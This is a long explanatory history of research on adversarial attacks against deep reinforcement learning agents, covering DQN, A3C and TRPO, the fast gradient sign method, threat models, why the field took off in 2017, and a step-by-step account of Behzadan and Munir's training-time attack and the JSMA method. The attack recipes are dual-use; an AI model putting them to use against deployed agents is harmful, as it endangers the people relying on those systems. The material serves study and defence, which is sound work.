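# How the deep reinforcement learning boom led to research on attacking neural policies

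## What is a neural policy, and what does it mean to attack one?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns to act by trial and reward. The agent takes an action, receives a number that scores the result, and over many attempts shifts towards actions that bring higher scores. Its policy is the rule that turns what it observes into an action. If that rule is a neural network, researchers call it a neural policy, and they call the methods that train it deep reinforcement learning (deep RL). A person who computes the right tiny change to a neural network's input can often make its output badly wrong. Since 2017, researchers have studied what this weakness means for networks that control something instead of labelling pictures, and have published both attacks and defences.

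### The parts of the problem, in Pong

The Atari video game Pong, in which two paddles hit a ball back and forth, is a simple example. The agent moves one paddle, and the game's program moves the other.

The state is the full situation at one moment, including the positions of the ball and paddles, the ball's speed, and the score. The emulator, the software that imitates the Atari console, holds the state in memory that the agent cannot access. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013), the agent received only an observation, which was the image on the screen. One image does not show which way the ball is going, so the network received the last four together, each converted to grey and reduced to 84 × 84 pixels.

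Papers often use "state" to mean the stack of images. In surveys such as *Challenges and Countermeasures for Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ilahi, Usama and colleagues, 2020), an "attack on the state space" often falsifies the images but leaves the game itself unchanged. Here "state" always means the true situation.

An action is a joystick move. The reward is the change in the game score, so in Pong the agent gains a point when the opponent misses the ball and loses one when it misses the ball itself. At most time steps the reward is zero. The return is the total over one episode, here one game. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, list returns for Pong that give a feel for the scale: −20.4 for random play, −3.0 for an expert human, 20.9 for their own trained agent. During training, algorithms usually discount later rewards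 by a factor γ between 0 and 1 for every step of delay:

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.99, for instance, a point won a hundred steps from now counts for about 0.37 of a point won at once.

A policy, written π, can be deterministic or stochastic. A deterministic policy always gives the same action for the same observation, while a stochastic policy assigns a probability to each action and the agent draws one. The value function V(s) is the return the agent can expect from state s onwards if it follows its policy. A Q-value, Q(s, a), is the expected return if the agent first takes action a in state s and then follows the policy. When the ball has just left the agent's paddle, "up" and "down" have nearly the same Q-value because the agent has plenty of time to correct a wrong move. When the ball is a few pixels away, the two Q-values can differ by a whole point.

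### How three algorithms produce an action

Most early attack papers used agents trained with one or more of three algorithms, which differ in what the network outputs.

A deep Q-network, or DQN, defines its policy implicitly, through estimates of Q-values. It takes the four images as input and has one output for each valid action (between 4 and 18 in the games that Mnih and colleagues used), which estimates that action's Q-value assuming the best possible play afterwards. The agent takes the action with the highest estimate. During training, the algorithm compares its old estimate Q(s, a) with a target, r + γ max Q(s′, a′), which is the reward just received plus the discounted best estimate for the next state s′, and adjusts the weights to shrink the squared difference. It draws its examples at random from a store of the last million frames, since consecutive frames are too alike to learn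 from efficiently, and it sometimes picks random actions so that the agent explores. Once training is over and the random actions stop, the choice is deterministic. An attacker who wants a different action only has to push another Q-value above the top one, which is harder when the gap between them is larger.

Asynchronous advantage actor-critic, or A3C, trains the policy directly. *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues, 2016) describes a network with two outputs on top of shared layers. One is a softmax, which turns a list of scores into probabilities that add up to 1, and the agent draws its action from these. The other is a single number, the estimate of V(s). Many copies of the agent play at once, each in its own copy of the game, and all of them update one shared set of weights. Every few steps, the algorithm adds the rewards received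 to the estimated value of the state reached, then subtracts the value it had predicted at the start. The result estimates an action's advantage, which is how much better it was than what the policy does on average. A positive advantage raises the action's probability and a negative one lowers it. The policy is the "actor" and the value estimate is the "critic", which is used only during training.

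Trust region policy optimization, or TRPO, also trains a network that outputs action probabilities. It plays whole episodes with the current policy, estimates how good each action was from the rewards that followed, and shifts probability towards the better ones. Its distinguishing feature is a cap on how much each update can change the policy, which keeps an update computed from limited experience from changing it too far. Schulman and colleagues measured the change by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, and set the cap at 0.01 in their simulated-robot experiments. The 2015 version of TRPO estimates how good actions are from sampled play alone, so it needs no value network.

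### Adversarial examples and the fast gradient sign method

The attacks came from image classification. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy and colleagues (2013) reported images that a person could not tell from ordinary ones but that a network misclassified. This was puzzling because the same networks did well on new, unaltered images. An input designed to make a model err is called an adversarial example.

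Finding one at first took a slow numerical search. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered a much quicker recipe, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), and an explanation of why it should work. The explanation begins with a linear function, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the products:

g(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Let the attacker change each input xᵢ by some amount ηᵢ, but by no more than ε in either direction. The output then changes by w₁η₁ + w₂η₂ + … + wₙηₙ. No term in this sum depends on any other, so the attacker can maximise them one at a time. The most that wᵢηᵢ can reach is ε|wᵢ|, which happens at ηᵢ = +ε if the weight is positive and at ηᵢ = −ε if it is negative. The best change is therefore

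η = ε · sign(w)

and it raises the output by ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|), or εmn if m is the mean absolute weight. Reversing all the signs lowers the output by the same amount.

The effect on the output grows with n, the number of inputs, because the limit ε applies to each input separately and doesn't shrink as inputs are added. An Atari agent of the kind described above has 84 × 84 × 4 = 28,224 inputs, each a brightness between 0 and 1. If ε is 0.001 and the mean absolute weight is 0.1, the output shifts by 28,224 × 0.001 × 0.1, or about 2.8. If that output is one action's score before a softmax and the other scores don't change, the shift multiplies the odds of the action by about 17, which would raise its probability from 10 percent to 65 percent.

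*Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (Huang, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) describes attacks on Atari agents that change pixel brightness by as little as 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. Ordinary digital images store brightness in steps of 1/255, or about 0.004, so this change is a quarter of the smallest step. The paper notes that the altered and original inputs become indistinguishable when converted to 8-bit images. This limits the threat, because altering the picture on the screen could not produce such a small change. An attacker restricted to changes of this size must alter the numbers inside the agent's software, after the image has been converted to finer values.

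Random noise of the same size does very little. If every weight has size 0.1 and the attacker picks each sign by coin toss, most of the terms cancel and the output typically moves by about 0.017, which is 168 times less (the square root of 28,224) than with the right signs. So a network can be quite robust to noise and still be highly vulnerable to an attack. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on images of handwritten digits with random noise added, and the network still misclassified 86 to 90 percent of FGSM examples.

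A neural network is not a linear function. FGSM treats it as one in the neighbourhood of the input at hand. The attacker takes the loss J, the number that training tries to make small, computes its gradient with respect to the input, and uses the signs of that gradient in place of the signs of the weights:

η = ε · sign(∇ₓJ)

Computing the whole change takes one gradient computation and no search. With ε = 0.25 on images of digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, Goodfellow and colleagues raised the error rate of a simple linear classifier to 99.9 percent and that of a deeper network to 89.4 percent. The deeper network's average confidence in its wrong answers was 97.6 percent.

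They took this success as evidence that networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly. However, *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) counted exactly how many linear pieces a network passes through between an original image and its adversarial version. There were many, and FGSM directions tended to cross more of them than random directions did, the opposite of what we would expect if near-linearity explained the vulnerability. The derivation above is sound for linear functions, and FGSM does fool real networks, but why it fools them so well is disputed.

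The limit ε is the attacker's perturbation budget, and its meaning depends on the norm, the rule for measuring the size of a change. The max norm (ℓ∞), used in the derivation, is the largest change to any single input. The ℓ₁ norm adds up the sizes of all the changes, so an attacker can alter a few pixels a great deal by leaving the rest alone. The ℓ₂ norm, ordinary Euclidean distance, falls between the two. Two attacks with ε = 0.001 can therefore look very different to a person if they use different norms.

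Computing the gradient requires the network's weights, which an attacker may not have. Attacks are still possible because an adversarial example made for one model often misleads another model trained for the same task, a property called transferability. The attacker trains a substitute model, uses it to compute the change to the input, and applies that change to the target's input. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) distinguishes transfer between different networks, between different learning techniques (say, from a neural network to a support vector machine), and even between models that perform different tasks. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) describes such attacks on commercial classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google.

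*Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) recounts a large-scale test in which it was easy to find examples that also made a second model wrong in some way, but examples built to produce one particular wrong answer rarely produced the same answer in another model. This limit on transfer will matter for agents. The survey calls the reasons for transferability unknown, but cites a 2019 proposal that different models learn the same fragile but useful patterns in the data. Before Huang and colleagues tested transfer between policies, they raised a reason to doubt that it would happen at all. Two image classifiers can learn from the same fixed dataset, but an agent collects its own experience as it plays, so two Pong agents that start from different random weights never train on quite the same images.

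### What an attacker can change, when, and with what knowledge

An attacker can target a classifier through its input or its training data. An agent acts in a loop with its environment, which gives an attacker more options. Pong again shows how these options differ.

- The attacker can alter the observations, by changing the images on their way from the emulator to the network. The ball flies on as before. The surveys by Ilahi and colleagues and by Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, both find that most published attacks are on the state space, and observations are the most common way in.
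- The attacker can falsify the rewards, for example by reporting a lost point as a won one. This works only while the agent is learning, since a finished policy does not use rewards to choose its actions.
- The attacker can replace the actions: the policy selects "up" and the emulator receives "down". For a robot, *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives the example of malicious hardware in the actuator, the part that carries out the command.
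- The attacker can change the environment itself, say the speed of the ball. The same paper mentions a road with a different surface and a robot with its weight shifted, so that a policy trained under the old conditions fails.
- The attacker can take over the other paddle and simply play. Every image the agent receives is then true and every move is legal.

The last two items overlap, because from the agent's side an opponent is another part of the world that reacts to its moves. They are still worth separating, because an attacker needs access to the game to change its physics but not to play against somebody. An opponent trained to beat one particular victim is called an adversarial policy. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024) uses the term more broadly, for any attacker that has learned its strategy by interacting with the target, including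 one that only tampers with images. Wu and colleagues also count direct changes to the network's structure or weights as an attack.

The timing of an attack matters as much as its point of entry. A test-time attack targets a trained agent and can ruin a game, but as *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (2020) stresses, it doesn't change the policy, so the agent plays as well as before once the attack stops. A training-time attack changes what the agent learns, so the damage can last after the attack ends. The learning loop can also amplify the damage. Mnih and colleagues, who were not discussing attacks, point out that an agent that currently prefers to move left will mostly collect experience from the left-hand side, and that such feedback can trap learning in a poor solution. An attacker who nudges an early preference therefore also influences the data the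 agent trains on next.

A white-box attacker knows the network's weights and can compute gradients directly, while a black-box attacker does not know the weights. Definitions of "black-box" otherwise vary widely. In one of the two scenarios that Huang and colleagues call black-box, the attacker knows the training environment, the learning algorithm, its settings and the shape of the network, and lacks only the random starting weights. Ilahi and colleagues call an attacker who knows the algorithm and works through a substitute model "grey-box", and reserve "black-box" for one who can only submit inputs and see the outputs. The meaning of a claim that an attack succeeds in the black-box setting therefore depends on what the attacker knew and could access.

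The threat model consists of what the attacker knows, what it can change and what it wants. The attacker usually wants to lower the victim's return. It may also want to cause a particular action or end state, or it may only want to study the agent closely enough to copy it, which Ilahi and colleagues class as a passive attack.

### Why a sequence of decisions is different

When someone fools a classifier, the mistake affects only that image and not the next one. An agent's actions, however, help determine its next state. A wrong move in Pong puts the paddle in a different place, which affects every later observation and decision. The agent may end up in positions that rarely occurred in its training, where its policy is poor even without further interference. But it also acts again a moment later, and may well recover if the attacker has stopped.

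This makes the share of wrong actions a bad measure of harm. An attacker could change nine moves out of ten while the ball is travelling away without affecting the score, but one changed move as the ball arrives loses the agent a point. In other tasks a single error does far more harm. Schulman and colleagues trained a simulated one-legged hopper that earned a bonus for every step it stayed up, and the episode ended when it fell. If one push at the wrong moment makes it fall, it loses that step's reward and all the rewards it would have collected afterwards. The natural measure is therefore lost return, which is the average total reward without the attack minus the average with it.

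Reducing a policy's return directly is harder than changing the label a classifier assigns. FGSM needs a loss that it can compute for the current input, and a Pong frame has no label for the correct move. The first test-time attacks instead treated the policy's highest-ranked action as the correct one. The resulting change to the input makes that action less likely at the current time step, but it doesn't take into account whether that time step matters to the return. Mnih and colleagues observe that the consequences of an action in an Atari game may appear only thousands of time steps later. An attacker who wants to do the most damage with the fewest changes has to predict those consequences, which is much the same problem that the agent had to solve to play.

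The attacker also has to work quickly. An attacker can take their time perturbing a classifier's input, but an agent in the physical world needs a new observation many times a second, and each one requires a new perturbation unless the attacker has found one that works for all of them. *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* sorts attacks by whether they can run in real time. Experimenters can pause an emulator between frames for as long as they like, so an attack that works in Pong may still be too slow to use against a moving car.

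## Why did attacks on neural policies become a research subject in 2017?

The first DQN paper appeared in December 2013 and the FGSM paper in December 2014, so both a neural policy to attack and a method for attacking it were public by the end of 2014. Yet the first papers to use adversarial examples against reinforcement learning agents appeared only in January and February 2017. In the two years between, researchers extended deep RL from Atari games to robots and Go, they learned to attack classifiers without access to the network's weights, and free software made it easy to try these attacks on RL agents. These developments explain the timing fairly well, and better than a sudden increase in reinforcement learning papers does.

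### Deep reinforcement learning from 2013 to 2016

Neural networks had learned to play a game by trial and reward long before DQN. TD-Gammon, a backgammon program of the early 1990s, used a small network to estimate the value of positions and reached a superhuman level by playing against itself. As Mnih and colleagues recount, the same method did worse in chess, Go and checkers. Many researchers concluded that backgammon was a special case, perhaps because the dice lead the program into positions it would not otherwise explore. Q-learning could also diverge when combined with a non-linear function such as a neural network, meaning that its estimates could keep growing instead of settling. Most researchers therefore used linear functions of hand-designed features, which had better convergence guarantees.

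DQN brought the network back. Mnih and colleagues worked at DeepMind, a London laboratory, and presented their results at a workshop in 2013. With the same settings for all seven Atari games they tried, DQN beat every earlier method on six and a human expert on three. A paper in *Nature* in February 2015 extended the test to 49 games. Kumaran and Hassabis (2015), in *From Pixels to Actions*, DeepMind's own account of that paper, reported that DQN outperformed earlier machine learning methods in 43 of the 49, and that in more than half of the games it performed at more than 75 percent of the level of a professional human games tester. The percentage is

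100 × (DQN score − random score) / (human score − random score)

so 0 stands for random play and 100 for the tester. The scale has no upper limit. The Pong returns quoted earlier for TRPO (20.9 for the agent, −3.0 for an expert human, −20.4 for random play) would come to 237.

A deep network wasn't necessary for scores like DQN's. *State of the Art Control of Atari Games Using Shallow Reinforcement Learning* (Liang, Machado and colleagues, 2015) identified assumptions about images that were built into DQN's network, put them into a simple linear representation, and got results competitive with DQN. If most researchers had taken this route, attacks from image classification would have needed more adapting, because policies would have chosen actions using fixed features computed from the pixels, not the pixels directly. But most of the follow-up work kept the network. OpenAI's reading list,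 *Key Papers in Deep RL*, includes four extensions of DQN from 2015 alone.

TRPO, also from 2015, showed that a neural policy could control simulated robots, whose actions are continuous forces instead of joystick moves. A3C, from 2016, lowered the cost of training an agent because it ran on an ordinary multi-core processor without a graphics card.

The best-known success was AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. Its engineers first trained a policy network to predict the moves of strong human players, then improved it by reinforcement learning in games against itself, and combined it with a search through possible continuations. In October 2015 AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, by five games to none. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, by four games to one. Hao (2019), in *We analyzed 16,625 papers to figure out where AI is headed next*, tracked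 the words in the abstracts of AI preprints and found that mentions of reinforcement learning rose rapidly. Hao writes that the October 2015 match had an immediate effect on researchers, but wrongly calls AlphaGo's opponent the world champion.

AlphaGo gave people a reason to care about neural policies, but it was hard to attack with the methods then available. Those methods made small changes to images, whereas AlphaGo's networks received the exact position of the stones, which can't be changed slightly. The first attacks targeted Atari agents, which take in images much as a classifier does. Huang and colleagues opened their paper by noting that neural policies had learned to play Atari and Go at a superhuman level, manipulate objects with a robot arm, walk in simulation, and drive on real roads. Driving made the security of such policies look like a practical question.

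### How fast the field grew

*Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson, Islam and colleagues, 2017) charts the field's growth by the number of reinforcement learning publications per year, taken from Google Scholar searches. Paper titles at a single conference give a narrower count that is easier to check. *过去10年NIPS顶会强化学习论文(100多篇)汇总(2008-2018年)* (AI研习社, 2019) lists the titles containing "reinforcement learning" at NIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences (now called NeurIPS). Its list for 2017 has 24 entries, but one title appears twice and another is only a fragment, which leaves 22. *Has ACL Lost Its Crown?* (2025) gives the total number of papers for four of the years.

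| Year | Titles with "reinforcement learning" | All NIPS papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 5 | 412 | 1.2% |
| 2015 | 2 | 407 | 0.5% |
| 2016 | 7 | 572 | 1.2% |
| 2017 | 22 | 681 | 3.2% |

The count was 11 in 2012, higher than in any of the next four years, and it reached 38 in 2018. By this measure, there was no boom until 2017. Authors submit papers to NIPS in spring and the conference meets in December, so the papers in the 2017 row reached the conference after the first attacks on policies had come out. The increase in papers therefore can't have caused those attacks, and the people who published them were early participants in the same boom.

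The numbers are small, and a count of titles misses relevant work such as TRPO, whose title does not contain the phrase "deep reinforcement learning". The phrase began to appear on the list in 2016, before the list grew much longer in 2017. None of the ten titles from 2013 to 2015 contains it, while two of the seven from 2016 do, and seven of the 22 from 2017. Workshops on the subject began earlier, in 2015. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017), a long survey, lists them at NIPS in 2015 and 2016 and at IJCAI, another large AI conference, in 2016.

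*Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) counted papers by keyword at five conferences on machine learning, language and vision. It found about 138 papers on reinforcement learning in 2017 and about 1,202 in 2025, with a smooth rise in between. The total number of papers at these conferences grew from 2,445 to 19,800, so reinforcement learning's share rose only from 5.6 to 6.1 percent. By these counts, reinforcement learning already had nearly its 2025 share of the field in 2017, when the attacks began, and most of its later growth came from the expansion of AI research as a whole.

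A broader count shows much slower growth. *Reinforcement Learning Research* covers 5,345 publications from 2009 to 2018 (according to its title) or 2016 (according to its abstract) in Scopus, a database of journals and conferences in all the sciences. It reports growth of 11.5 percent a year, which doubles the number of publications roughly every six years. An average over the whole period could fail to show a late jump, but "boom" seems to describe the leading machine learning conferences better than the whole literature.

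### Attacks on classifiers from 2013 to 2016

By the end of 2014, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) let attackers generate adversarial examples without a slow search, though they still needed access to the network's weights. This speed helps more in attacking agents than classifiers, because a single game of Pong contains more than a thousand observations to alter.

In 2016 Nicolas Papernot, then a doctoral student at Pennsylvania State University, and his colleagues attacked classifiers when they could see only the classifiers' outputs. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) explains that the attacker submits chosen inputs to the target and trains a substitute model to imitate the labels that come back, then uses the substitute for a transfer attack. This method is promising for attacking deployed agents, since an attacker can usually see an agent's actions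 but not its weights.

Also in 2016, Alexey Kurakin, Ian Goodfellow and Samy Bengio printed adversarial images on ordinary paper and photographed them with a phone, and a classifier still got many of the photographs wrong. In the example OpenAI reproduced, it labelled a washer as a safe. The perturbations had to be large enough to remain effective after printing and photographing, so the experiment doesn't show that changes of 0.001 would work outside software. But it was evidence against the objection that adversarial examples exist only as numbers in memory, and it led Huang and colleagues to suggest that paint on a road might confuse a car's lane-following policy.

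Nearly all of this work concerned classifiers. When Huang and colleagues reviewed it in February 2017, they mentioned only one study of reinforcement learning, *Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks* (Behzadan and Munir, 2017). It was a technical report, released the month before, on interfering with an agent's training.

### The software that made the step cheap

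A researcher needs a working agent before they can attack it. In 2013, getting one meant finding a suitable simulator, writing the learning algorithm from its published description, and tuning it until it worked. By the end of 2016, free code was available for every part.

The simulator, the Arcade Learning Environment, was the oldest piece. Marc Bellemare and colleagues at the University of Alberta introduced it before DQN. It puts dozens of Atari games behind one programming interface. Every game outputs a screen image and a score and accepts joystick moves, so an agent or an attack written for one game runs on the others with little change.

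OpenAI Gym, released in 2016, extended the idea to other kinds of task, including simulated robots. A program calls one function to start an episode and another to take an action. The second function returns the next observation, the reward, and whether the episode has ended. This design happens to suit attackers, because all observations pass through one place in the code, where a few extra lines can alter them before the policy receives them.

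Code for learning algorithms was available too. In 2016, Yan Duan, Pieter Abbeel and colleagues at Berkeley released rllab, a library with reference implementations of TRPO and other methods. Independent programmers had rebuilt DQN and A3C and posted their code. *Learning from the memory of Atari 2600* (2016), from the University of Warsaw, cites Nathan Sprague's version of DQN, for example. Huang and colleagues ran their experiments in rllab, connected it to the Atari games through Gym, and took DQN and A3C from outside implementations. For attacks, Goodfellow and Papernot maintained cleverhans, an open-source library for generating adversarial examples.

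The hardware was also modest. Behzadan and Munir trained their DQN to play a Python version of Pong on one machine rented from Amazon, with eight processor cores and a 4-gigabyte graphics card.

The same algorithm could perform very differently depending on whose code researchers borrowed, and few people had measured this at the time. Henderson and colleagues trained TRPO on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, using the same network shape but three different public implementations. The average return was 1,939 with the code they credited to the original TRPO work, 834 with code from Duan and colleagues, and 205 with code from OpenAI. They also trained ten agents with identical code and settings, changing only the random seed, and split them into two groups of five. The groups' average learning curves differed significantly. If one algorithm seems more vulnerable than another in an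 attack paper, the difference may therefore come as much from the codebases, or from a few lucky and unlucky training runs, as from the algorithms.

### Who combined the two fields

Huang and colleagues' paper brought together researchers who had worked on attacking neural networks and researchers who had worked on training policies. Goodfellow had led the FGSM paper and co-written both of the 2016 papers on black-box and printed attacks. Papernot had led the black-box paper. Abbeel had co-written TRPO, one of the three algorithms under attack, and had built rllab with Duan. Abbeel and Duan held positions at both Berkeley, where first author Sandy Huang was based, and OpenAI, where Goodfellow worked.

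OpenAI's involvement alone does not explain the timing, since Behzadan and Munir, at the University of Nevada, Reno, had no part in these earlier projects and published first. They also attacked agents that were still learning, while Huang and colleagues attacked agents that had finished training. Huang and colleagues knew of the earlier report, so the two papers are not fully independent, but a month is little time to plan and run experiments on four games and three algorithms. That two groups reached the subject separately within weeks suggests that what the research required had become widely available.

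Another possible explanation is the growth of deep learning as a whole. Nesta, a British innovation foundation, classified 10,674 of 116,730 computer science preprints as deep learning and found especially fast growth from about 2014. With so many more people working on neural networks, someone was bound to attack every kind of network eventually, and attacks on speech recognition and text classifiers date from 2016. This growth surely contributed, but it doesn't explain so well why DQN went unattacked for almost two years after it became famous in February 2015, when FGSM could already have been used against it. The black-box results and the shared software explain that delay better because both date largely from 2016. We can't tell from the dates alone how much each factor mattered.

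### How OpenAI presented the problem

On 24 February 2017, sixteen days after the date of Huang and colleagues' paper, OpenAI published a post for a general technical audience. The same five researchers wrote it with Jack Clark, who ran OpenAI's communications. They called adversarial examples "a concrete problem in AI safety that can be addressed in the short term", and said that fixing them was hard enough to need serious research.

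The post's argument starts from the question people usually associate with AI safety: how to make sure that reinforcement learning agents far more intelligent than humans do what their designers intended. No such agents existed to experiment on, but the post argues that adversarial examples show simple algorithms already behaving in unintended ways, which researchers can study today. Attacks on policies were relevant to this argument because they targeted reinforcement learning agents. The post describes a Pong agent that moves its paddle down when it should go up, and an agent playing Seaquest, an underwater shooting game, that no longer spots its enemies.

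This argument has a gap, because the Pong agent fails when somebody has computed an input to make it fail, while the worry about very capable agents is that they could go wrong with no attacker present. A defence against small changes to pixels might do nothing for an agent whose reward was badly chosen. But the two problems share a requirement stated in the post: a model has to give good outputs for every possible input, although it works on only a small fraction of them in ordinary use.

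Most of the post explains why defences fail. Its main example is gradient masking, which means defending a model by denying the attacker a useful gradient. Suppose a classifier outputs only "airplane" instead of "99.9 percent airplane, 0.1 percent cat". A tiny change to the image now leaves the output unchanged, so the attacker can't tell which direction leads towards "cat". But every image that fooled the classifier before still fools it, and the attacker can find such images using a substitute model with ordinary gradients. A DQN agent that reveals only its chosen action is in the same position as this classifier.

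The post reported that the two defences with some success so far, adversarial training and defensive distillation, also masked gradients by accident. Defensive distillation trains a second network on the probabilities that a first network assigns to each class. Against both defences, examples transferred from another model often worked where a direct attack failed. Every defence tested had blocked some attacks but remained vulnerable to an attacker who knew about it. The post ended by inviting readers to work on the problem, possibly at OpenAI.

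### Worst-case thinking before 2017

The idea of an agent facing an adversary was much older than deep RL. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley defined what he called stochastic games, now also known as Markov games. Two players choose actions at the same time, and the pair of actions determines both the reward and the probabilities of the next state. In the zero-sum case, where one player's gain is the other's loss, the value of a state satisfies

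V(s) = max over π of min over o of Σₐ π(a) [ r(s, a, o) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a, o) V(s′) ]

Here π gives the first player's probability of choosing each action a, o is the opponent's action, and P gives the probability of each next state s′. The first player picks the probabilities that do best against the opponent's most damaging reply. Shapley proved that such values exist. In his version, the game has a chance of stopping at each step, which has the same effect as γ.

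Michael Littman brought Shapley's max–min into reinforcement learning in 1994. He used it to replace the maximum in the Q-learning target and tested the result in a two-player soccer game on a small grid. He then froze each trained policy and trained a new opponent, a "challenger", against it. The policies from ordinary Q-learning won no games against their challengers, because they were deterministic and a challenger could learn to predict them. The max–min policies did much better against theirs. The challengers were very close to what researchers would call adversarial policies more than twenty years later. But Littman's game was small enough to store every Q-value in a table, and both players always knew where everything was.

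In robust Markov decision processes, which Garud Iyengar and, separately, Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui worked out in 2005, the adversary is uncertainty about the environment. The designer specifies a set U(s, a) of transition probabilities that might be the true ones, and the agent plans for the worst member of the set:

V(s) = maxₐ min over P in U(s, a) of [ r(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′) V(s′) ]

Suppose one move in Pong returns the ball with a probability between 0.6 and 0.9, and another with a probability of exactly 0.7. An agent that uses the midpoint of the range, 0.75, chooses the first move. A robust agent uses the lowest value, 0.6, and chooses the second. Control engineers had long taken a similar approach by designing controllers for the worst disturbance, and in 2005 Jun Morimoto and Kenji Doya trained a reinforcement learning controller against a second learner that produced the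 disturbances.

Reinforcement learning researchers already knew the work on robustness well when DQN appeared. Two of the eight NIPS papers from 2013 and 2014 in AI研习社's list have this kind of robustness in their titles. The theory covers environments that behave worse than expected, but it assumes that the agent still observes the true state. A separate theory dealt with imperfect observations, but it treated the errors as random with known probabilities, whereas an attacker picks the most harmful error each time.

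Researchers in machine learning security studied false inputs. In 2006 Marco Barreno and colleagues classified attacks on learning systems by whether the attacker influences the training data or only probes the finished system, whether the aim is to let something harmful through or to make the system useless, and whether the attack has a specific target. In 2012 Battista Biggio and colleagues developed an algorithm to compute training examples that make a support vector machine, a kind of classifier, less accurate. In 2013 they attacked finished systems, using gradients to alter malicious PDF files until a detector accepted them. Szegedy and colleagues published their adversarial examples at about the same time.

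Much of the threat model for attacks on agents, including the distinction between test-time and training-time attacks, comes from earlier research on attacking classifiers such as spam filters. That research didn't involve an environment that responds to the system's decisions, since a spam filter's mistake doesn't change the next message.

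## What did the first study of attacks during training show?

In *Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks* (January 2017), Behzadan and Munir asked whether an attacker who changes only what a learning agent sees could make it learn a policy of the attacker's choice, which they called policy induction. They showed only that such an attacker could keep a Pong agent losing, which is weaker than making it learn a chosen policy.

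### What the attacker knows and can change

The attacker can alter any pixel in the frames sent to the victim, as long as the change stays below a limit ε, but can't alter the score. The attacker knows the victim's input format and reward function, but not its weights or exact architecture. Behzadan and Munir thought an attacker could guess the architecture well enough from the type of input, since an agent that receives images probably uses a convolutional network. An attacker who didn't know the reward function could estimate it from the victim's behaviour.

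The attacker also has to alter each frame before the victim sees it, by acting faster than the victim samples its surroundings, by delaying the frame, or by predicting it. For systems outside games, the two researchers suggested rearranging objects or lighting part of a scene with a laser pointer, and they warned of drones that learn to collide with things. They tested none of this, and in their experiment the game software changed the pixels.

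### How the attack is meant to work

Before the victim starts to learn, the attacker trains a separate DQN on the attacker's own reward. This gives the policy that the victim is supposed to pick up. The attacker also sets up a replica of the victim's DQN with random weights. Then, at every time step:

1. The attacker observes the current frames s, the victim's action a, the reward r and the next frames s′.
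2. The attacker's own policy gives the action it would take in s′.
3. Using the replica, the attacker computes a small change δ that gives this action the highest Q-value in s′.
4. The attacker trains the replica on the same experience, so that it keeps learning alongside the victim.
5. The victim receives s′ + δ instead of s′.

The altered frame corrupts the target r + γ max Q(s′, a′), towards which the victim adjusts its estimate Q(s, a). The 2015 version of the algorithm computes the second term with an older copy of the network, which it refreshes at fixed intervals, so the attacker needs a rough idea of how often this happens. Under attack the target becomes

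r + γ max Q(s′ + δ, a′)

The reward is still correct, but the rest of the target is an estimate for a frame that the game never produced. Suppose that r is 0, γ is 0.99, and the network rates "up" at 0.6 and "down" at −0.2 in the true frame. The target for the previous action should be 0.594. If the altered frame lowers "up" to 0.1 and raises "down" to 0.3, the target falls to 0.297, and the previous action looks half as good. The targets for earlier frames depend on this estimate, so the error spreads backwards through the game. The victim also acts on the altered frame. Unless it is exploring, it moves down, and the result is added to the experience it trains on.

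Behzadan and Munir argued that such updates push the victim towards the attacker's policy, but this is doubtful. The target includes the highest Q-value but not which action had it, so raising the Q-value of "down" in one frame does not directly teach the victim to prefer "down" there. And because the attacker can't falsify the score, a move that loses a point still earns −1, which lowers its Q-value in later updates. The attacker therefore has to keep finding changes that work against a network learning from true rewards.

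### The saliency-map method

Behzadan and Munir used FGSM and the Jacobian saliency map algorithm (JSMA) to make one particular action look best. JSMA comes from *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015). FGSM changes every input slightly, while JSMA changes a few inputs by a lot.

JSMA starts by computing how much each output Fⱼ of the network changes when each input xᵢ changes. The table of all these derivatives is the Jacobian. If the attacker wants output t, each input gets the score

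Sᵢ = (∂Fₜ/∂xᵢ) × |Σ ∂Fⱼ/∂xᵢ|, summed over all outputs j other than t

provided that the first factor is positive and the sum is negative. Otherwise the score is 0. A pixel therefore scores highly if brightening it raises the wanted output and lowers the others in total. The algorithm brightens the best pixels, recomputes the scores, and repeats until the network gives the wanted output or the number of changed pixels reaches a limit.

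Few single pixels meet both conditions, so Papernot and colleagues searched for pairs. In their example, one pixel raises the wanted output by 5 but also raises the others by 0.1, and a second lowers the wanted output by 0.5 but lowers the others by 6. Neither qualifies alone, but together they add 4.5 to the wanted output and take 5.9 from the others. In tests on images of handwritten digits, the method made the network classify an image as the chosen wrong digit in 97.1 percent of attempts. It changed 4 percent of the pixels on average, or about 32 out of 784, and took less than a second per image.

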